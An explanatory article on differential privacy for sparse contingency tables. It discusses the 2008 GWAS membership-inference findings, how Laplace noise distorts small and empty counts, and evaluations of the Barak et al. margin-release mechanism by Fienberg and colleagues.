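# Differential privacy on sparse data: why added noise makes small counts unreliable, and what this means for statistics about AI training data

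## Why do aggregate statistics need protection, and what does differential privacy promise?

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that published statistics would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. Organizations provide it by adding enough random noise to what they publish. Cynthia Dwork and three other computer scientists introduced the idea in 2006. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have since adopted it, though NIST, the US standards institute, warns that a lack of common standards still hampers its use. The noise makes the statistics less accurate, especially small counts.

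Many of these statistics are contingency tables, which count how many people fall into each combination of categories, such as age group by county by diagnosis. Each combination is called a cell. As the number of categories grows, most cells end up empty or hold only a few people, and the table is then called sparse.

A count or an average over thousands of people can be unsafe to publish, even though nobody's record appears in it. Until August 2008, geneticists worked on the assumption that such statistics were safe.

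### How one person shows up in an average

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) compares the DNA of people who have a disease (cases) with the DNA of people who do not (controls). It compares them at hundreds of thousands of SNPs, which are positions in the genome where people differ by a single letter. The study's summary gives how common each variant is among cases and among controls at each SNP, so it is in effect a long series of small contingency tables about the same people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had put these summaries online for anyone to download and required an application only for the individual records (NIH, *Modifications to Genome-Wide Association Studies (GWAS) Data Access*, 2008).

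*Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) presents a forensic method for testing whether a suspect's DNA is present in a sample left by many people. The method needs the suspect's genotype, the variant frequencies in the mixture, and the frequencies in a reference population of similar ancestry. Everyone carries two copies of each SNP, so a person's frequency for a given variant is 0, 0.5 or 1. At each SNP, the investigator measures this value's distance to the reference frequency and subtracts its distance to the mixture's frequency. A positive result means the person is closer to the mixture.

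Suppose the reference frequency is 0.5, the person carries two copies of the variant, and the 99 other people in the mixture average exactly 0.5. The mixture's frequency is then 0.505, and the difference in distances is 0.005. Chance variation between samples is several times larger, so one SNP is not enough to tell whether the person is in the mixture. But the person's DNA shifts the mixture toward their genotype at every SNP, while chance variation goes in both directions and partly cancels. Over 10,000 independent SNPs, the total shift is 10,000 times as large as for one SNP, while the total chance variation is only 100 times as large.

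In simulations with the genotypes of 1,423 people, Homer and colleagues needed between 10,000 and 50,000 SNPs to detect someone who had contributed between 0.1% and 10% of the DNA. They also mixed real DNA in the lab, in some cases from more than 200 people, and identified the known contributors they tested for, with no false positives in any of the larger mixtures. A parent's genotype was enough to detect a son or daughter. They concluded that a published GWAS summary is also a mixture, so anyone who has a person's genotype can test whether that person took part.

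According to an NIH fact sheet (2008), NIH took the summary files off its public sites on 25 August 2008, four days before the paper was published, and the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium and the Broad Institute withdrew theirs too. *NIH takes two OA DNA databases offline to protect patient privacy* (Open Access News, 2008), citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that two of the databases covered more than 60,000 patients. NIH knew of no misuse. An attacker would first need a dense genetic profile of the target, which few people outside research could obtain at the time. The attacker could then learn whether the target was among the cases or the controls, and so whether the target had the disease.

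### How strong was the attack?

A year later, *Needles in the Haystack* (Braun, Rowe and colleagues, 2009) pointed out that Homer and colleagues had tried their test only on people who were in the mixture or in the reference group. They had assumed, without testing it, that the false-positive rate for people in neither would match the textbook value. This assumption holds if the person, the mixture and the reference group all come from the same population, the two groups are of similar size, and the SNPs are independent. In practice, people inherit neighboring SNPs together, and even two groups of Americans of European descent differ enough to make the calculation inaccurate.

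Braun and colleagues took a breast cancer study of 2,287 women, held out 200 of them, and ran the test on those 200 against summaries of the rest. The threshold should have produced 5% false positives, but the test wrongly identified 69% of the held-out women as participants. It did even worse on 90 Yoruba people from another project, placing all of them in the study. Cutting the number of SNPs to 50,000 reduced the false positives among the held-out women to 21%, still four times the intended rate. Prior odds also matter, because the participants in any one study are a tiny fraction of the population. Even a test that catches 99% of participants and wrongly flags only 5% of others gives 90% confidence only if the attacker already thought the chance of participation was about one in three.

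This is a serious objection to using the test to find out whether a stranger took part in a study. It matters much less when the attacker, perhaps a colleague or relative, already knows that the person took part. Braun and colleagues found that the test correctly sorted 2,083 of the 2,087 actual participants into cases and controls, and that a relative's DNA could serve in place of the participant's own. They also found that participants and non-participants had clearly different scores, although an attacker had no reliable threshold for separating the two groups. They did not rule out that better methods would provide one.

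*Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, by Dwork, Smith and colleagues, describes a proof that an attacker can use exact averages to tell whether someone is in a dataset, with an arbitrarily small chance of error, once the number of attributes is somewhat larger than the number of participants. The proof assumes independent attributes and a reference sample from the same population, which are close to the conditions that Braun and colleagues found hard to meet. The survey also shows that when the number of attributes is roughly the square of the number of participants, an attacker can identify at least some participants even from very inaccurate averages, so blurring the averages slightly may not protect everyone.

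In both results, more participants make the attack harder. In *Sharing extended summary data from contemporary genetics studies*, Bacanu (2017) cites a similar rule that the power to detect a participant in a genetics study depends roughly on the ratio of independent markers to sample size. Bacanu argues that summaries from contemporary studies are unlikely to threaten anyone's privacy.

NIH came to much the same view, and in November 2018 it reopened the summaries of most studies to everyone. Green (2018) explained in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* that the data were useful and that in ten years NIH had heard of nobody matching a person to a study this way except researchers showing that it could be done. The institution that submits the data can choose to keep the protection for studies of isolated populations and of rare or stigmatizing traits, according to NIH's *Responsible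 Use of Human Genomic Data Informational Resource*. A draft policy from NIH (2025), open for public comment until March 2026, still lists genomic summaries among the data that typically need no access control.

One of the original reasons not to worry has since weakened. Companies now sequence a customer's DNA for a moderate price, so getting someone's genotype from a discarded coffee cup is easier than people often assume, according to the review *Privacy considerations for sharing genomics data*. NIH kept exceptions for rare traits and small populations, where tables of counts become sparse.

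### The guarantee

Closing the files and reopening them both rested on a judgment about what attackers could do at the time. Differential privacy replaces that judgment with a condition on the publishing procedure. The condition refers to two datasets, x and y, that differ only in one person's data. A procedure M, which takes a dataset and produces a partly random output, satisfies differential privacy with parameter epsilon (ε) if

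Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(y) ∈ S]

for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible outputs. Because x and y can trade places, the bound works in both directions. At epsilon = 0 the output cannot depend on anyone's data at all, and is useless. Larger values permit more accuracy and give less protection.

An observer may want to find out whether a person, Anna, is in the data. The published output can multiply the observer's odds that she is by at most e^ε, even if the observer already knows everyone else's record.

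| Epsilon | Largest change in the odds | A belief of 50% can rise to | A belief of 1% can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 times | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.72 times | 73% | 2.7% |
| 10 | about 22,000 times | 99.995% | 99.6% |

At an epsilon of 0.1, the observer learns almost nothing about Anna. At 1, a suspicion can grow noticeably stronger, but real doubt remains. At 10, the guarantee alone no longer prevents an observer who first thought Anna's presence unlikely from becoming nearly certain of it. These are upper limits, and a particular release may reveal far less. Dwork and colleagues advise thinking of epsilon as a small constant no larger than 1.

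The guarantee does not cover facts about the population. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, anyone who knows that Anna smokes learns that her risk of cancer is higher, but they would have learned this without her data too.

A common variant adds a second parameter, delta (δ):

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(y) ∈ S] + δ

Delta is a small probability by which the guarantee may fall short. When delta is zero, the guarantee is called "pure". A procedure that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's whole record satisfies this inequality with epsilon = 0 and delta = 1/n, so careful users set delta far below 1/n.

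Neither formula defines what counts as one person's data, so the publisher decides. The privacy unit is what the guarantee protects, which can be a person or only a single record, conversation or text sequence. A guarantee of epsilon for one record weakens to k times epsilon for someone who contributed k records. If a dataset protects single conversations at epsilon = 1, a person with ten conversations in it has a guarantee of only epsilon = 10.

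### Noise for one count

To meet the condition, a publisher first works out the statistic's sensitivity, which is the most that one privacy unit can change it. Adding or removing one person changes a simple count by at most 1. The same is true of a table in which each person falls into a single cell, because only that cell changes. Some publishers instead compare datasets of equal size, replacing one person's data with another's. One cell can then lose a person while another gains one, so the table's sensitivity is 2.

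The Laplace mechanism, the standard method for counts, adds random noise from a distribution with a sharp peak at zero and exponential tails. The scale of the noise, b, is the sensitivity divided by epsilon. The chance that the noise exceeds t in either direction is e^(−t/b), and its standard deviation is about 1.4 times b.

Suppose a county has 40 residents with a certain disease, including Anna. With epsilon = 1, the noise scale is 1, and the published figure falls within 3 of the true count 95% of the time. Say the county publishes 41.3. An observer who knows about the other 39 patients compares two explanations: a true count of 40 with noise of 1.3, or a true count of 39 with noise of 2.3. The first is e, or about 2.72, times as likely as the second. If the county had published 38.2, the second would have been more likely by the same factor. Epsilon = 1 guarantees that no published value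 can make either explanation more than e times as likely as the other. This holds because the two true counts differ by 1, and the likelihood falls by a factor of e with each additional unit of noise.

At epsilon = 0.1, the scale is 10 and the 95% range is plus or minus 30, so the county's 40 patients could easily appear as 15 or 65. At epsilon = 10, the noise is small enough that rounding to the nearest whole number recovers the exact count more than 99% of the time. The noise does not depend on the size of the count, so a county with 40,000 patients would receive noise of the same scale.

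If the county published its count ten times with fresh noise, anyone could average the ten figures and remove much of the protection. Under the rule of composition, k releases about the same people, each with guarantee epsilon, have a joint guarantee of k times epsilon. The rule also applies to ten different tables. A publisher who wants a total epsilon of 1 for ten tables can give each table 0.1, which means ten times the noise in every cell. Publishers who tolerate a small delta can add less noise when there are many releases. Dwork and colleagues show that with bell-shaped Gaussian noise, the noise on each answer grows with the square root of the number of answers, so each of 10,000 answers needs about 100 times the noise of a single answer, rather than 10,000 times.

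The other rule, post-processing, is that no later computation on the output can weaken the privacy guarantee unless it uses the original data again. The county can therefore round its noisy counts, set negative ones to zero or adjust them to add up to a published total without weakening the guarantee. An attack like that of Homer and colleagues is also a computation on published figures, so the same bound applies to it, whatever other DNA the attacker holds.

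## Why does the same noise damage sparse tables more than dense ones?

The Laplace noise on a count has a standard deviation of √2/ε, whether the count is 5 or 5 million. At ε = 1 this is about 1.4 people, which is 28% of a count of 5 but 0.14% of a count of 1,000. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* list this bigger impact on small groups as a hazard because it can create or amplify systemic bias.

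In a sparse table, the empty cells cause more trouble than the small ones. Suppose 1,000 people answer six questions with ten possible answers each. The table of all combinations has 1,000,000 cells. If no two people give the same six answers, 1,000 cells hold one person each and 999,000 hold nobody. A publisher then adds Laplace noise with epsilon = 1 to every cell. The noise moves each count up or down by an average of 1, so the errors add up to about 1,000,000 in a table that counts only 1,000 people. If the publisher had tabulated only one question, the same people would fill ten cells with about 100 in each, and the errors would add up to about 10.

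### False people in empty cells

The publisher must also add noise to empty cells, because leaving them at zero would break the privacy guarantee, as Rinott, O'Keefe and colleagues (2018) explain in *Confidentiality and Differential Privacy in the Dissemination of Frequency Tables*. An observer may know that nobody in a certain area and age group has a disease, except perhaps one person. If empty cells always stay at zero, a zero shows that this person does not have the disease, and any other value shows that they do. Only cells for impossible combinations, such as employed infants, can safely go without noise.

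In the million-cell table, the noise exceeds 3 in about 2.5% of cells. As a result, about 24,900 empty cells show a value above 3, compared with about 68 of the cells that hold a real person. Someone searching the table for small groups would therefore mostly find cells that contain no one.

The publisher can delete all values below a threshold. The threshold has to be near ln(500,000), or 13.1, to let through only about one empty cell. A cell with one person passes only if its noise exceeds 12.1, which happens about three times in a million, so most likely all 1,000 real cells disappear.

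Lowering the threshold keeps more real cells, but it increases the number of false ones by the same factor. For any threshold above 1, a cell with one person is e (about 2.72) times as likely to pass as an empty cell, which is the largest ratio the privacy guarantee permits at epsilon = 1. There are 999 empty cells for every occupied one, so about 368 false cells pass for each real one. Thresholds work much better for larger groups. A cell with 16 people would pass the threshold of 13.1 about 97% of the time.

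A publisher who accepts a small delta can add noise only to the non-empty cells and then set everything below a threshold to zero. *Differentially Private Release of Hierarchical Origin/Destination Data with a TopDown Approach* (2024) points out that this method never puts false counts in empty cells but biases the results. With epsilon = 1 and a delta of one in a million, the paper's formula gives a threshold of about 30. Every cell in the million-cell table would then almost certainly be set to zero, and so any total computed from it would also be zero.

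Noise also makes sparse tables very large. The original data fit in a list of 1,000 occupied cells, but after the noise is added, all 1,000,000 cells are nonzero. With ten questions instead of six, there would be ten billion cells. The publisher can avoid generating them all by drawing at random how many empty cells would have passed the threshold, then placing that many false cells at random in the table. This gives the same kind of output for far less work, but the proportion of false cells stays the same.

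### Totals that drift or swell

Adding many cells together may not give a reliable total in a sparse table. Positive and negative errors partly cancel, so the noise in a sum grows only with the square root of the number of cells, but a sum over a modest number of people can involve a huge number of cells. Each answer to one of the six questions covers 100,000 cells and about 100 people, and the noise in this sum has a standard deviation of about 450.

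The publisher could have counted the answers to each question directly. Each person would then appear in six small tables, so the sensitivity would be 6 and the standard deviation of the noise about 8.5. Statisticians call such tables margins, because they result from summing a larger table over some of its categories.

But publishing more margins adds noise to all of them. Rinott and colleagues calculate the noise for a table with four attributes of ten categories each. If users obtain the two-way margins by summing noisy cells, each entry has a standard deviation of about 14/ε. If the agency publishes only the six two-way margins, the standard deviation falls to 8.5/ε. If it publishes the full table and all its margins, the standard deviation is about 21/ε for every entry. The agency therefore has to decide in advance which tables people will need most.

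The noise also makes about half of the empty cells negative, and statistical agencies are reluctant to publish negative counts. Replacing these values with zero brings each of these cells closer to its true count. But it removes the negative errors and leaves the positive ones, as *Locally Differentially Private Frequency Estimation with Consistency* (2019) explains for systems that add noise to each person's data before collecting it.

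In the million-cell table, each empty cell ends up with 0.5 people on average, and the total rises from 1,000 to about 500,000. An answer that 200 people gave and one that 20 people gave both appear to have been given by about 50,000. The publisher could scale everything down until the total is 1,000 again, but the 1,000 occupied cells would then contain about 2.4 people in total. If the publisher had scattered 1,000 people over the table at random, those cells would contain 1 person in total, on average.

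A better correction cannot remove this bias entirely. *Observations on the Bias of Nonnegative Mechanisms for Differential Privacy* (2021) proves that any rule for making Laplace-noised values non-negative is biased for at least some true values. *Bias and Variance of Post-processing in Differential Privacy* (2020) also attributes the bias in adjusted counts to the requirement that they be non-negative.

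In dense tables the bias hardly matters, because the noise almost never pushes a count below zero. *Integer Subspace Differential Privacy* (2022) reports a test on US county populations in which none of the 1,000 noisy versions contained a negative count.

Rinott and colleagues recommend publishing the negative values and advising users to add up the cells they need before replacing negative values with zeros. The total of the million-cell table would then be right on average, but its standard deviation would still be about 1,400, more than the number of people in the table.

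### Contradictory margins and unstable ratios

When a publisher adds noise to several margins separately, the margins no longer agree. One table may give a county's population as 10,002 and another as 9,999, and a small adjustment will reconcile them. With small counts, one table may show nobody over 80 in a county while another shows three people over 80 with diabetes there, which is impossible in a real population. To reconcile these tables, the publisher has to add a group of people to the first or remove one from the second.

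Noise can badly distort a ratio when the denominator is small. Suppose one group has four cases of a disease and another group of the same size has two, so the true ratio is 2. At epsilon = 1 for each count, the noisy denominator falls below 0.5 about 11% of the time. If the numerator stays at 4, the ratio is then above 8 or negative. With 400 and 200 cases, the noisy ratio would stay between 1.95 and 2.05 at least 90% of the time.

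Shoham and Ligett (2025), in *Differentially private ratio statistics*, note that a ratio of two counts with Laplace noise has no mean, because the denominator can be arbitrarily close to zero. They still find that the noisy ratio works well at modest counts, and is almost always within 0.1 of the true ratio when both counts are at least 50 and epsilon is above 1. *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Relative Risk and Odds Ratio* (2026) also finds little distortion when counts are in the hundreds, and severe instability when they are very small.

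### Is the noise larger than the sampling error?

Small counts are often unreliable even without added noise. If a survey draws people at random and finds n of them in a small category, another survey of the same size would find a somewhat different number. The standard deviation of this sampling error is about √n. The table compares it with the standard deviation of the privacy noise, with both shown as percentages of the count.

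| Count | Sampling error | Noise at epsilon = 1 | Noise at epsilon = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 141% | 1,414% |
| 5 | 45% | 28% | 283% |
| 50 | 14% | 2.8% | 28% |
| 200 | 7.1% | 0.7% | 7.1% |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 0.14% | 1.4% |

The noise is larger than the sampling error only when the count is below 2/ε². That threshold is 2 people at ε = 1 and 200 at ε = 0.1.

Shoham and Ligett similarly argue that, for ratios, privacy noise causes serious problems only where sampling error already does, so a study large enough to detect an effect without the noise should usually still detect it with the noise. In their simulations with expected counts between 50 and 100, confidence intervals at epsilon = 1 were about 20% wider than without the noise.

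This is reassuring for someone who wants a few moderately large counts from a survey, but much less so for someone who wants to sum over a sparse table. How the noise in a sum compares with its sampling error depends on the average count per cell, because every empty cell adds noise but almost no sampling error. The million-cell table averages 0.001 people per cell, so the sampling error of its total would be about 32 people, while the noise would be about 1,400.

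The epsilon in the formula applies to a single table. If ten tables equally share a total epsilon of 1, each has an epsilon of 0.1, and the noise is the larger error for all counts below 200.

The comparison with sampling error does not apply to a full census, which has no sampling error because it tries to count everyone. If a town needs to know how many children live there now, all of the noise is additional error. The same is true of complete administrative records, such as a register of everyone who receives a benefit.

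Each survey respondent usually stands for many people, so the sensitivity of an estimated count is the largest weight that any respondent can have, as Rinott and colleagues point out. Suppose a survey estimates that 50,000 people have some trait, based on 50 respondents who each represent 1,000. At epsilon = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1,400 people, or 2.8%, which is the same relative error as for an unweighted count of 50. The relative error depends on how many people answered, and a large published estimate can rest on very few respondents.

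Filling in missing answers can raise the sensitivity further. Survey statisticians sometimes replace a missing answer with one from a similar respondent, so one person's data can affect several records (Charest and Drechsler 2026, *Differential Privacy and its Application to Survey Data*).

### Experiments with sparse and dense tables

Rinott and colleagues tested how much sparseness matters when the number of people stays the same. They simulated 10,000 people with two unrelated attributes and sorted them into a table of either 100 or 1,000 cells. They then added Laplace noise, capped at 7 in either direction, and ran a standard chi-square test for a relationship between the attributes. With 100 cells, the noise rarely changed the correct conclusion that the attributes were unrelated, but with 1,000 cells, the test falsely showed a relationship unless epsilon was above 2.

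The chi-square statistic divides each cell's squared difference between the actual and expected counts by the expected count, then adds up the results, so the same noise has a larger effect when expected counts are small. At epsilon = 1, noise increases the squared difference by about 2 on average. With 1,000 cells and an expected count of about 10 in each, this adds roughly 200 to a statistic whose normal standard deviation is about 43. With 100 cells and an expected count of about 100 in each, it adds roughly 2 to a statistic whose normal standard deviation is about 13.

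A user who knows how the publisher generated the noise can allow for it. Rinott and colleagues simulated tables of 100 cells with about 50 people in each. At epsilon = 0.1, a standard test that ignored the noise gave 87% false positives instead of the intended 5%. A test that accounted for the noise gave 3%, but it detected a real relationship only 51% of the time, compared with 79% for the standard test on the original data. At epsilon = 0.5, the corrected test detected the relationship 76% of the time, compared with 82% for the test on the original data. The statistician Stephen Fienberg and two colleagues had already warned in 2010 that ignoring the noise can lead to unreliable conclusions.

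In *Utility and Disclosure Risk for Differentially Private Synthetic Categorical Data*, Raab (2022) used ten real datasets to produce synthetic data, artificial records meant to have the same statistical patterns as the real ones. The datasets came from a Polish survey of 5,000 people and from US survey records on just over a million people, and some of the US datasets were limited to one area with about 13,000 people. The tables had between 60 and 3.4 million cells, and in the sparsest more than 98% of the cells were empty.

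One method added Laplace noise to every cell of the full table, replaced negative values with zero or a small positive number, and rescaled the results into probabilities for generating artificial people. It did not produce usable data for any of the ten datasets. Raab explains that replacing the negative values in a sparse table inflates the total, so rescaling shrinks the large counts, as in the million-cell example.

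For the densest datasets, this result is worse than the size of the noise would suggest. One table had only 70 cells for more than a million people, or about 15,000 per cell on average. Adding or subtracting a few people should hardly affect counts of that size, so something else may have contributed to the poor result.

The other method added noise only to the two-way margins and then looked for a full table that fits them. Raab scored the results on a scale where 1 means the synthetic data match the original as well as one could expect, and scores under 30 are generally usable. The average score over the two-way margins was under 30 for all ten datasets at epsilon = 1, for eight at 0.5, and for four at 0.1.

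The datasets with more variables did worse, partly because they were sparser and partly because they had more margins, so each margin received more noise. It is fairer to compare two datasets with the same seven variables and the same noise, one with a million people and the other with 13,000. At epsilon = 0.5, the larger dataset scored 20 and the smaller one 47.

Two-way margins lose information even without noise, because they do not record how three variables vary together. In the large US datasets with five or more variables, the worst three-way relationship scored above 80 before Raab added any noise, and noise at epsilon = 1 made little difference to that score. For some of the sparser Polish data, the fitting procedure had not converged after 5,000 rounds at low values of epsilon. Raab suggests that the noise may have made the margins impossible to reconcile.

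## What did Fienberg and colleagues find on sparse contingency tables?

Raab's more successful method, which added noise only to selected margins, follows an idea that six computer scientists, including Cynthia Dwork, proposed in 2007. Stephen Fienberg and two other statisticians reported initial tests of their version on three tables in 2010. Yang, Fienberg and Rinaldo gave a fuller account in *Differential Privacy for Protecting Multi-dimensional Contingency Table Data* (2012). They extended the method to attributes with more than two categories, tested it on four tables, and concluded that the method does not suit the large sparse tables that statistical agencies often produce.

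### Why statisticians publish margins

Statisticians usually analyze contingency tables with log-linear models, which specify which attributes are related. The simplest model treats them all as unrelated. If 30% of people smoke and 20% have high blood pressure, this model predicts from those two totals alone that 6% are in both groups. Fitting a model that includes relationships requires one margin for each group of related attributes. These margins contain everything in the table that helps to fit the model, so an agency can publish them instead of the full table.

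One of the four tables describes 70 offspring of a fungus, barley powdery mildew. Each offspring has one of two variants at each of six positions on a chromosome, labeled A to F, which makes 64 possible combinations. A model with five related pairs, which form the chain D–A–B–E–C–F, fits the data well. One would expect a chain if offspring tend to inherit neighboring positions together. Fitting this model requires only five margins, one for each pair, with four counts each.

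### How the mechanism works

In *Privacy, Accuracy, and Consistency Too*, Barak, Chaudhuri and colleagues wanted to publish such margins with differential privacy. Adding noise to each margin separately produces margins that contradict each other, while adding noise to every cell produces errors that accumulate when the cells are summed. To avoid both problems, they add noise to a different set of numbers, called Fourier coefficients, from which anyone can calculate the chosen margins.

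When attributes have two categories, one of these coefficients is the total number of individuals. Each attribute has a coefficient equal to the number of individuals in its first category minus the number in its second. Each pair of attributes has a coefficient equal to the number of individuals whose two values match minus the number whose values differ.

The mildew data cover a total of 70 offspring. Variant 1 is more common than variant 2 by 4 offspring at position A and by 8 at position B. 6 offspring have matching variants at A and B, and 64 have different ones, so the coefficient for the pair is −58. The number with variant 1 at both positions is (70 + 4 + 8 − 58)/4 = 6. Changing the signs gives the other three counts in this margin, which are 31, 33 and 0.

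The five margins require 12 coefficients: the total, six for single positions and five for pairs. Replacing one offspring with another changes each coefficient by at most 2, so the sensitivity is at most 24, and the mechanism adds Laplace noise of scale 24/ε to each coefficient. Barak and colleagues first divide all the coefficients by 8, which doesn't change the result. At ε = 1, the noise on each coefficient, including the total of 70, has a standard deviation of about 34.

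Suppose the noise changes the four coefficients from 70, 4, 8 and −58 to 50, 14, −2 and −70. The counts in the margin would then be −2, 34, 26 and −8. To avoid negative counts, the mechanism uses a linear program, a standard optimization method, to find a table with no negative cells that keeps the largest difference between its coefficients and the noisy ones as small as possible.

If this margin were the only one, the smallest possible discrepancy would be 10. The margins (0, 34, 26, 0), (0, 32, 28, 0) and (0, 36, 24, 0) all achieve it. Yang and colleagues point out that when no table matches the noisy coefficients exactly, there are typically infinitely many equally good solutions.

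The mechanism then rounds every cell to a whole number and adds up the cells to obtain the margins. The margins are always consistent with each other because they all come from one table. The linear program and the rounding are post-processing, so they do not weaken the privacy guarantee.

This approach is best suited to tables with many attributes. It makes the margins less noisy than adding noise to every cell would, but only if the number of coefficients is below the square root of the number of cells. All the two-way margins of 16 yes/no attributes require 137 coefficients, well below 256, the square root of the table's 65,536 cells. The mildew margins require 12 coefficients, which is more than 8, the square root of that table's 64 cells. At epsilon = 1, the noise in each mildew margin count has a standard deviation of about 17 before the linear program, compared with about 11 if the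 publisher had added noise to all 64 cells and summed them. The approach also adds more noise than the cell-by-cell method for the other two tables of yes/no attributes that Fienberg and colleagues used, so some of the loss they found comes from this mechanism rather than from differential privacy itself.

### The four tables and the tests

Barak and colleagues had not determined how their method would affect statistical analyses. Yang and colleagues tested this on tables that vary considerably in sparsity.

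| Dataset | Individuals or households | Cells | Empty cells | Average count per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barley mildew | 70 | 64 | 42 | 1.1 |
| Czech car workers | 1,841 | 64 | 1 | 29 |
| Rochdale households | 665 | 256 | 165 | 2.6 |
| Journey to work | 2,291 | 256 | 183 | 8.9 |

The Czech data come from a study of risk factors for coronary thrombosis and cover smoking, blood pressure and four other attributes. The Rochdale survey recorded eight yes/no attributes of married couples, such as whether the wife was economically active and whether the husband was unemployed. The journey-to-work table combines four home zones, four work zones and 16 income categories. This table is synthetic because its makers had already altered census data to protect privacy.

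Yang and colleagues varied epsilon from 0.005 to 2 in steps of 0.01 and ran the mechanism fifty times at each value, or about 10,000 times per table. They compared the published tables with the originals in several ways, including the total number of individuals, the counts in the margins and the model a researcher would fit to them.

Fienberg and colleagues judged the results by weighing privacy risk against utility, as statisticians had already done for other methods of protecting data. The National Institute of Statistical Sciences' *Disclosure Risk vs Data Utility* (2001) describes a chart that plots risk against utility for different settings of a method. In one example, statisticians added noise to a housing survey and measured risk as the share of 771 unusual records that an attacker could still match to the originals. Beyond a certain amount of noise, the risk fell only slightly while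 the utility fell sharply, so there was little reason to add more.

Yang and colleagues measured risk by epsilon and did not try any attacks on their own tables. Epsilon limits what any attacker could learn, so it is a stricter measure than the one in the housing example, which was the success of one particular attack.

### What happened to the data

The total number of individuals in the published tables varied widely. Yang and colleagues found this variation to be a serious problem for statistical analysis even at epsilon = 2, which they consider a rather weak guarantee. At this setting, the noise on the mildew table's total of 70 has a standard deviation of about 17.

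At epsilon = 0.01 it is about 3,400. The linear program tends to raise the total further because the difference between two groups cannot exceed the total, and at least one of the noisy differences is usually very large. At very low values of epsilon, the published totals were orders of magnitude too high.

The margins were also inaccurate. Over a wide range of epsilon values that give good privacy, the errors in a margin added up to much more than the number of individuals in the table.

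Judging by its size relative to the average count, the noise should distort the three yes/no tables to very different degrees. At epsilon = 1, before the linear program, the noise in a single count has a standard deviation of about 17 in the mildew margins, where the average count is also about 17. The standard deviation is about 29 in the three-way Rochdale margins, where the average count is 83, and about 16 in the largest Czech margin, where the average is 115. An error of 14% in the Czech counts may be tolerable for some purposes, but an error of nearly 100% in the mildew counts is not. At epsilon = 0.1, the noise is ten times as large and exceeds the average count in all three tables.

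Yang and colleagues then fitted the chosen log-linear model to the original and the published margins and compared the two sets of predictions. Their distance measure runs from 0 for identical predictions to 2 for predictions with no cells in common. Half the distance is the share of individuals who would have to move to other cells to turn one prediction into the other.

For comparison, they calculated how far the original model was from a uniform table, which has the same number in every cell. This distance was 0.83 for the mildew data, 0.86 for the Czech data and 1.43 for the other two. When epsilon was small, the model fitted to the published margins was about as far from the original model as the uniform table was. A researcher could have done about as well by ignoring the data and assuming that all combinations were equally common. Even at the largest values of epsilon, the fitted model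 was still quite far from the original.

They found similar damage to the likelihood ratio statistic, a standard measure of how well a model fits. This result is harder to interpret for the journey-to-work table because the model did not fit the original data well either. Its statistic on the original data was 366, whereas a model that fits should have a value of around 134.

The tests gave the mechanism one advantage, because earlier analyses of the exact data had already identified suitable models and therefore which margins to publish. The privacy guarantee does not cover a choice made by looking at the data. An agency with a new dataset would have to choose the margins in advance or use part of its epsilon to select them.

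### Tables that cannot exist

In a large proportion of the mildew runs, no table of non-negative counts matched the noisy coefficients. One empty cell in the margin for A and B is enough to explain this. No offspring has variant 2 at both positions, so the true count is 0, and the noise makes it negative half the time, however large epsilon is. When that happens, the linear program can only find an approximate match.

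Yang and colleagues seem mistaken in arguing that the theory does not account for this additional error because the proof by Barak and colleagues assumes that an exact match exists. The original table has no negative counts, so the linear program can always choose it. The best solution is therefore at least as close to the noisy coefficients as the original table is, and the adjustment to any coefficient cannot exceed the largest noise added. Barak and colleagues use this argument in their proof and allow for both errors. The adjustment can still double the largest error in a coefficient, and Yang and colleagues found that it was often very large in practice.

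### How informative is the error bound?

Barak and colleagues proved an upper limit on the errors. If the chosen margins require m coefficients, then with probability 1 − δ, the errors in a margin with j yes/no attributes add up to at most

2^j × 8m × ln(m/δ)/ε + m

Here δ is the probability that the limit fails to hold, not the privacy parameter delta. For the mildew margins, j is 2 and m is 12, so with epsilon = 1 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 384 × ln(240) + 12, or about 2,117.

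This upper limit is useless for a table of 70 offspring, because replacing all four counts in a margin with zeros would make a total error of only 70. The actual error can be much smaller than the limit. Before the linear program, the noise in the four counts of a mildew margin adds up to about 52 on average, which is roughly a fortieth of the limit but still large for 70 offspring.

The limit does not depend on the number of individuals. For 70,000 offspring it would still be 2,117, or about 3% of the total. Barak and colleagues had large datasets like this in mind when they wrote that their errors could be smaller than the sampling error. If the four combinations in a mildew margin were equally common, the noise would match the sampling error at about 1,500 offspring for epsilon = 1 and about 150,000 for epsilon = 0.1.

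Yang and colleagues are too optimistic when they reply that dense tables need little or no protection, and that good accuracy in large samples is therefore of little use. As Barak and colleagues note, even large counts can reveal information about one person if an agency publishes them repeatedly. If a company reports 5,000 employees with a certain illness one day and 5,001 the next, anyone who knows that only one person joined in between learns that the new employee has the illness. Homer and colleagues also detected individuals in averages over many people.

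### How far does the conclusion reach?

Yang and colleagues think the method either adds so much noise that it obscures the data or gives guarantees with little practical value. Their results support the point about noise for small, sparse tables, but whether the guarantees have practical value is a judgment about how much privacy is enough. At epsilon = 2, an observer who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that someone is in the data can become at most 88% certain. Whether this is acceptable depends on how sensitive the data are.

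The largest table they tested had 256 cells and 2,291 people, so the results do not directly show what would happen in a national survey or census. More attributes usually require more coefficients and therefore more noise, but having more people in the data can offset this, as in Raab's tests with about a million people.

Yang and colleagues say they evaluated one algorithm, not differential privacy in general. They argue that publishers should design and evaluate privacy methods for the particular data, especially when tables are sparse. They call a newer algorithm, which measures only the most informative quantities, promising but say its statistical performance was still unclear. Hardt, Ligett and McSherry (2010), in *A Simple and Practical Algorithm for Differentially Private Data Release*, had tested this algorithm on the mildew, Czech and Rochdale tables. It was noticeably more accurate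 on all three than a modified version of Barak and colleagues' mechanism.

### Publishing exact margins instead

For the time being, Yang and colleagues preferred an older approach, in which an agency publishes some margins exactly and withholds the others. The agency chooses which to publish by calculating what a reader could deduce about each cell of the full table. If 3 of 100 patients live in a certain village and 98 of the 100 tested positive, then at least 1 and at most 3 of the villagers tested positive. Publishing more margins narrows these ranges.

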